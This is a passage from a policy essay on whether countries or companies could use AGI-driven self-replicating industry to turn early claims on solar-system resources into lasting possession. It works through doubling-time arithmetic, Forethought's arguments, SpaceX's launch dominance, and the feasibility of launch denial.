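*How to Make the Future Better* adds some milder options. Governments could ban the use of certain space resources or require many countries to approve each claim. They could also write a rule that takes effect only if an intelligence explosion begins or the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. New space laws could include a clause making any claim outside the solar system depend on international agreement. Forethought thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because few officials expect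 anyone to need it in the next few decades.

These limits also bind only those who accept them. Forethought makes the same objection to national rules on AI development, which would put the countries that obeyed them at a disadvantage unless others adopted them too. The disadvantage could be very large in space, since the Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. A country that kept to the rules while a rival began to collect that energy might never catch up.

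Violations are easier to detect in space than in software because large launches and structures in orbit are hard to hide. Countries could therefore respond step by step, each holding back as long as the others did. Forethought also expects that if international law clearly forbade a seizure of resources, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A rule might therefore deter even a state that had never signed it, because the other countries would have agreed on when to act. This would depend on how many of the states able to act had joined. A limit that every country except the United States accepted would not cover SpaceX.

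## Whether AI could turn a claim into possession before rivals arrive

Spain took 52 years to follow its claim to Florida with a lasting settlement, and by then French colonists were already there. Many early claims failed for similar reasons. Settling the land took decades, and other countries could build ships in the meantime.

Some writers on AI expect it to remove the delay between claiming territory and occupying it. A country that could fill a place with working machines in a few years would not need outsiders to respect its claim, because they would find the place occupied when they arrived. The argument is mainly about space, since governments already hold nearly all the habitable land on Earth.

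### Factories that build factories

A self-replicating industry would make all of its own parts. Robots would dig ore, refine it, build solar panels for power and assemble more robots, which would do the same. The system would keep doubling in size as long as it had material, energy and a way to get rid of heat. Ten doublings would make it about a thousand times larger, and twenty about a million times.

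Colonies grew in the same way, but slowly. Benjamin Franklin estimated in 1751 that the number of British colonists in North America doubled every 20 to 25 years. At the slower rate, a colony that landed ten years before an equally large rival would be only about a third larger when the rival arrived.

The value of a head start depends on how many doublings fit into it. If the lead lasts L months and the industry doubles every D months, the first mover will have grown by a factor of 2 to the power L/D when the second begins. To draw level at once, the second must start with that many times as much equipment:

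| Doubling time | 4-month lead | 1-year lead | 4-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
| 6 months | 1.6 times | 4 times | 256 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 4,096 times | 280 trillion times |

If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio between them stays the same. A rival that started a year later with equal equipment would end with a fifth of the total if doubling took six months, and with almost nothing if doubling took one month.

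Nobody has built an industry like this, even on Earth. AI matters because such an industry involves thousands of different processes, which no human crew could run and repair on an asteroid. Damon Binder, a physicist by training, has argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, would set off an "industrial explosion". Vasco Grilo, who reposted Binder's interview with Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thought Binder's analyses showed that such an explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was.

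### What a latecomer would have to spend

An essay on an online forum applies this arithmetic to a race to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. The first collectors would power the mining of asteroids, and the metal would go into more collectors, which would power more mining.

The writer estimates that after four years of this the first mover's collecting area would be about 80 times its starting size, and after five years about 150 times. If a country or a rich company had spent $500 million to begin, a rival that noticed four years later would have to spend $40 billion to catch up, and might not be able to build and launch that much equipment at any price.

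Growing 80-fold in four years means doubling about every seven and a half months. But going from 80 to 150 in the fifth year is slightly less than one doubling, so growth slows in the writer's figures. The multiple also depends on the latecomer having no better design. If the first mover doubled once a year and the latecomer twice, the latecomer would close an 80-fold gap in a little over six years.

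The model leaves out fighting because the writer assumes that the world has outlawed conflict in space and that rivals only compete. The $500 million is an arbitrary example, not a cost estimate. The writer gives only a 20% chance that anyone could disguise such a project as asteroid mining, and expects the disguise to fail soon.

Readers raised several objections. One thought that no capable country would wait a year, because machines that could build a swarm could also build self-replicating industry on Earth, so everyone who had them would already be racing. This is a good objection to the four-year gap, though it doesn't affect the arithmetic. The same reader thought the writer's estimate of more than 20 years for construction might be far too long, since a starting colony of a million tonnes that doubled every month could take Mercury apart in about four years.

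Another reader objected that hardly any of the technology exists, and compared today's few, poorly funded space-mining researchers to a medieval blacksmith facing a modern battery factory. An effort larger than the Apollo programme might close the gap faster, but nobody could keep it secret. The writer conceded that the construction dates were a personal judgement based on unfinished modelling, and that a shortage of something like computer chips or thruster fuel might determine the speed of construction.

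The two readers disagree about how soon AI could turn a claim into possession, but both of their views make a long, unnoticed head start less likely, because the technology either comes quickly and reaches several countries at about the same time, or comes slowly and visibly.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also pull ahead without claiming any new territory. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, examines whether the leader in AI could gain a decisive strategic advantage just by growing faster, without aggression or rule-breaking.

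Countries have recently grown at roughly steady rates, so two countries growing at the same rate keep the same relative size. AGI could change this because a country could invest its output in more AI and robots, whose work would raise output further. Its growth rate would then rise as its economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the curve Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets the pace.

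As an invented example, let country A start with an output of 10 and country B with 5, and let k be 0.005 for both:

| Year | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 20 | 6.7 | 75% |
| 15 | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| 19 | 200 | 9.5 | 95% |

The formula gives A an infinite output in year 20, so it must stop applying before then. Davidson also notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

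Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a unit. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world on its own. Davidson thinks this is possible, because Britain's share grew eightfold in the industrial revolution and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half.

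No country can make everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to work out for itself how to build the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that a country whose economy doubled every year or faster might accept a deep but brief drop in output in exchange for permanent dominance. It could also end its trade gradually, so that its output never fell.

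Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. A leader has to discover each technique, while others can buy the product and take it apart, train their own AI on the leader's, or steal the design. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American AI would earn the most by helping people abroad, such as Germans building robots in Germany. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Portugal had similar trouble with sailors such as Magellan, who took what he knew to Spain.

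A reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks would stop once AI systems did the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. That condition is hard to meet, because other countries would have good reason to do both if they saw a small country about to overtake them.

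Davidson thinks a single company could also come to own more of the world's productive equipment and buildings than everyone else, though this is less likely. These are worth about $400 trillion, so a company that had acquired $1 trillion of them would need to double its holdings nine times. It might have nine months before a rival's AI caught up, which would mean doubling every month. Davidson originally expected doubling to take about a year just after AGI, but later thought the company's chances were better because its AI might improve a great deal before it started building.

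A lead of this kind would normally fade, because others would catch up once the leader ran out of things to discover. But if the leader took most of the solar system's energy while it was ahead, it could keep that share after losing its technical lead. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the new resources.

### Whether holding is easier than taking

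In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), Will MacAskill argues that the first division of the stars could last indefinitely. The argument depends on defence-dominance, which means that holding something requires far fewer resources than seizing it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. But if a civilisation eventually discovers every useful technology, there will be no new weapons to find, and defenders who have the advantage at that point can keep it.

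The final distribution of star systems would then depend heavily on the first, even though owners could still trade or give systems away. If systems went to whoever reached them first, the groups that were strongest when settlement began would hold almost everything from then on. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. MacAskill thinks settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small probes to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too, would take only as much energy as the Sun emits in minutes or hours.

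The essay assumes that star systems are easy to defend and does not work out how a war over one would go. Beren (2025), a blogger who admits to not being a physicist, has tried to do this for a war between two galaxies 2.5 million light years apart, each with a civilisation that uses all its stars. The attacker has three weapons:

- Giant lasers could destroy a planet almost at once and without warning. But they would aim at where the target was expected to be, using information five million years old by the time the beam arrived. They could hit stars but would mostly miss habitats that kept changing course.
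- Heavy projectiles at nine-tenths of the speed of light could steer towards a moving target. The defender might have 250,000 years to notice them, and would only need to push them slightly off course.
- Invasion ships would have to slow down as they arrived, which would make them visible for thousands of years and require them to carry fuel for braking.

Beren concludes that a prepared defender would have a large advantage, but that a young or careless civilisation clustered around its stars would be very vulnerable.

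Most of the defender's advantage here comes from distance. MacAskill's argument is about star systems, and the nearest is only about four light years away, so an attacker there would be using information less than ten years old. The forum writer on Dyson swarms guesses that in a war between two developed star systems, a defender would need only a fifth of an attacker's energy, or perhaps a twentieth. But the writer expects attackers to have the advantage in the first 20 years or so after settlement, when a few spacecraft face one another without prepared defences.

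Attackers may already have the advantage near Earth. Goodman argues in *Offensive Dominance in Space* that better weapons, more mobile spacecraft and better tracking of objects in orbit all help attackers. If attackers have the advantage, the first to reach a star system might not keep it. Territory could change hands by force until defences became strong enough to prevent it, and the division at that point would last.

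Defence-dominance would also protect latecomers. A rival that fortified a small foothold would be as hard to remove as the leader. A first mover that wanted everything would therefore have to stop others from getting established, which would be easiest while they were on their way up from Earth.

### How large the present leads are

No country or company has the machines these arguments require, but two current leads may affect who gets them first. The research group Epoch AI compares the best closed AI models, which customers can use only through their developer, with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open models have been an average of four months behind since January 2026, based on data that run to about May. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

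*How far behind are open models?* finds a larger gap on some tests. Across 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. The longer estimate may be a better guide, because developers can train models to do well on questions they have seen, but it is still under a year.

Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the true lead could be longer. Rivals who download an open model also need chips to run it. But a lead of four to ten months is far shorter than the half-century Spain had in Florida, and short even compared with the time engineers usually take to develop a rocket. It would be decisive only if AI and industry sped up so much that several doublings happened within those months.

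Launch is much more concentrated. SpaceX carried about 75% of the mass that reached orbit in 2025 and made 94% of American launches, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *SpaceX’s hold over orbit matches East India Company’s grip on maritime trade* (2026). The researchers, Alessio Terzi and Stefano Marcuzzi, estimate that the Dutch East India Company carried 72% of the trade around the Cape of Good Hope at its peak in the 1710s. Only Portugal had a larger share, with 100% in the 1570s.

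Portugal's share did not last, since Dutch ships were sailing to the East Indies by the 1590s. SpaceX's position is recent, as its share was below 10% in 2014. But its rivals have to match a reusable rocket that kept getting cheaper to fly while they designed their own. The average cost of launching a kilogram to low orbit fell from $15,000 in the early 2000s to $4,000 in 2025.

SpaceX can already keep others waiting without any legal claim to orbit. About 79% of its Falcon 9 missions in 2026 have carried its own Starlink satellites, up from 54% in 2020, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX is crowding rivals off the rockets they depend on*. At least seven spacecraft companies have heard that Falcon 9 has no room for them until 2028 or 2029. This affects firms that buy launches much more than it affects China, which has its own rockets.

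The United States' lead in launch capacity may soon grow. In a Forethought podcast (2026), Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why the country could have around 99% of the world's capacity once Starship, SpaceX's giant new rocket, is flying.

With such a share, the leader could launch 99 times as much starting equipment for a self-replicating industry as everyone else, putting it about 6.6 doublings ahead. That is a head start of more than six years if doubling takes a year, or about seven months if it takes a month. SpaceX's 75% share in 2025 amounts to a lead of only about one and a half doublings over the rest of the world combined. A rival needs to launch only the first piece of such an industry. At the 2025 price, the $500 million in the forum essay would pay to launch at most 125 tonnes to low orbit, with nothing left for the equipment, so that first piece would have to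 be very small.

### Pulling up the ladder

A launch leader might try to stop rivals from reaching space, for example by filling low orbit with debris. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) finds this less effective than it sounds, because a rocket leaving Earth passes through the crowded region in about eight minutes, while a satellite stays there for years. The paper puts the present chance of a fatal collision on the way through at about one in two million. If debris made the journey 500,000 times more dangerous, about 78% of rockets would still get through, so a country would have to launch about 1.28 rockets for each one that got through.

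Spreading debris on purpose could do more to block launches. By the paper's worst-case formula, about 6,000 tonnes of millimetre-sized fragments would cause an average of one collision per launch, which would stop nearly two-thirds of unshielded rockets. But shielding would help rockets survive, the fragments would fall back to Earth and need replacing, and they would also destroy the leader's own satellites. The debris would spread around the whole planet, and there is no "Gibraltar-style" narrow passage where one country could block another's ships.

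Weapons could be more selective. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* suggests that better methods of launch denial may exist, and that armed forces probably already consider them when planning how to stop nuclear missiles during launch. The United States is working on a missile defence system, now called Golden Dome, that would do this. President Trump's order for it calls for large numbers of interceptors in orbit that can hit a missile while its engines are still burning, according to FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026). A rocket carrying a satellite climbs in much the same way as a missile, so a system that could hit one might be able to hit the other.

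In 1961 the US Air Force started a programme to put missile interceptors in orbit. FPRI considers Golden Dome more or less the same as Brilliant Pebbles, a later plan that grew out of President Reagan's missile defence programme. Low satellites circle the Earth in about an hour and a half, so at any moment most of them are far from a given launch site, and a defender needs a great many. The Pentagon wants thousands, but Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit* points out that this constellation does not yet exist.

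Cheap launch makes a constellation like that more practical, so a launch leader could be the first to have one. But rivals would see it going up and have time to respond. The responses discussed on the Forethought podcast include jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. A rival could also explode a nuclear weapon in orbit. Garretson (2026) warns in *Resilience from Above* that one such explosion could cripple the satellites of the United States and its allies. The side with the most satellites would lose the most, which makes the threat tempting for a country that is far behind.

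Shooting down another country's rockets would also break the Outer Space Treaty's promise of free access, and against a nuclear power it could start a war on Earth. As in the hawk–dove game, a leader has reason to hold back as long as it would lose more in a fight than the prize is worth, but the prize here is most of the Sun's energy. Parrack expects the United States to build the ability to shut others out but not use it. That may be right, but rivals could not be sure, and they would have to decide what to do before the system was complete.

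### Three questions to ask of an early claim

The history and the arithmetic suggest a rough test, which is to compare how long the claimant will take to occupy the place with how soon a capable rival can arrive. If the claimant occupies it first, the claim becomes possession and the document declaring it hardly matters. Otherwise, the claim depends on whether the claimant can afford to keep the rival out and is willing to pay for it.

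Counting from 1494, Spain took 30 to 40 years to conquer central Mexico and Peru and about 70 to hold Florida, and it never occupied most of the land farther north. A rival ship, Cabot's, crossed the Atlantic within three years, but rivals took more than a century to found lasting colonies on the mainland north of Florida. To keep rivals out, Spain had to send an expedition across the Atlantic and then maintain a permanent garrison. It paid for this in Florida, which lay near the route of its treasure fleets, but not in Virginia or Canada.

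The test fits the outcome fairly well, since Spain mostly kept what it had occupied first. But the case shows a weakness in treating arrival as one date, because a ship that trades and leaves does not displace anyone.

In an invented AI case, a country called Northmark claims the solar system and lands a self-replicating factory on an asteroid. Its industry doubles every six months and needs 30 doublings, or 15 years, to use most of the Sun's energy. A rival, Southmark, arrives a year later with a quarter of the equipment Northmark first landed. Northmark has doubled twice by then, so its industry is 16 times larger than Southmark's, but it still occupies almost none of the solar system and has 14 years of building left.

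If both keep growing at the same rate and nobody fights, Northmark ends with about 94% of the energy and Southmark with 6%. Southmark's share would still be more than a hundred million times the sunlight that reaches Earth. Southmark could defend that share against Northmark, which would have about 16 times as much energy, if defenders needed a twentieth of an attacker's energy, but not if they needed a fifth.

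Northmark could avoid the problem by stopping Southmark's rocket near Earth in the first year. That would be easy and low-risk if Northmark already had interceptors overhead and Southmark could not retaliate. If Southmark still had working nuclear missiles, Northmark might lose its cities, and both sides might prefer that Northmark offer Southmark a guaranteed share.

With a doubling time of one month, the 30 doublings would take two and a half years. Southmark would still arrive before Northmark had finished, but Northmark would be more than 16,000 times larger and would have little need to shoot down rival rockets. Southmark would have its chance to bargain before Northmark launched, while the factory was still on Earth and probably contained parts from several other countries.
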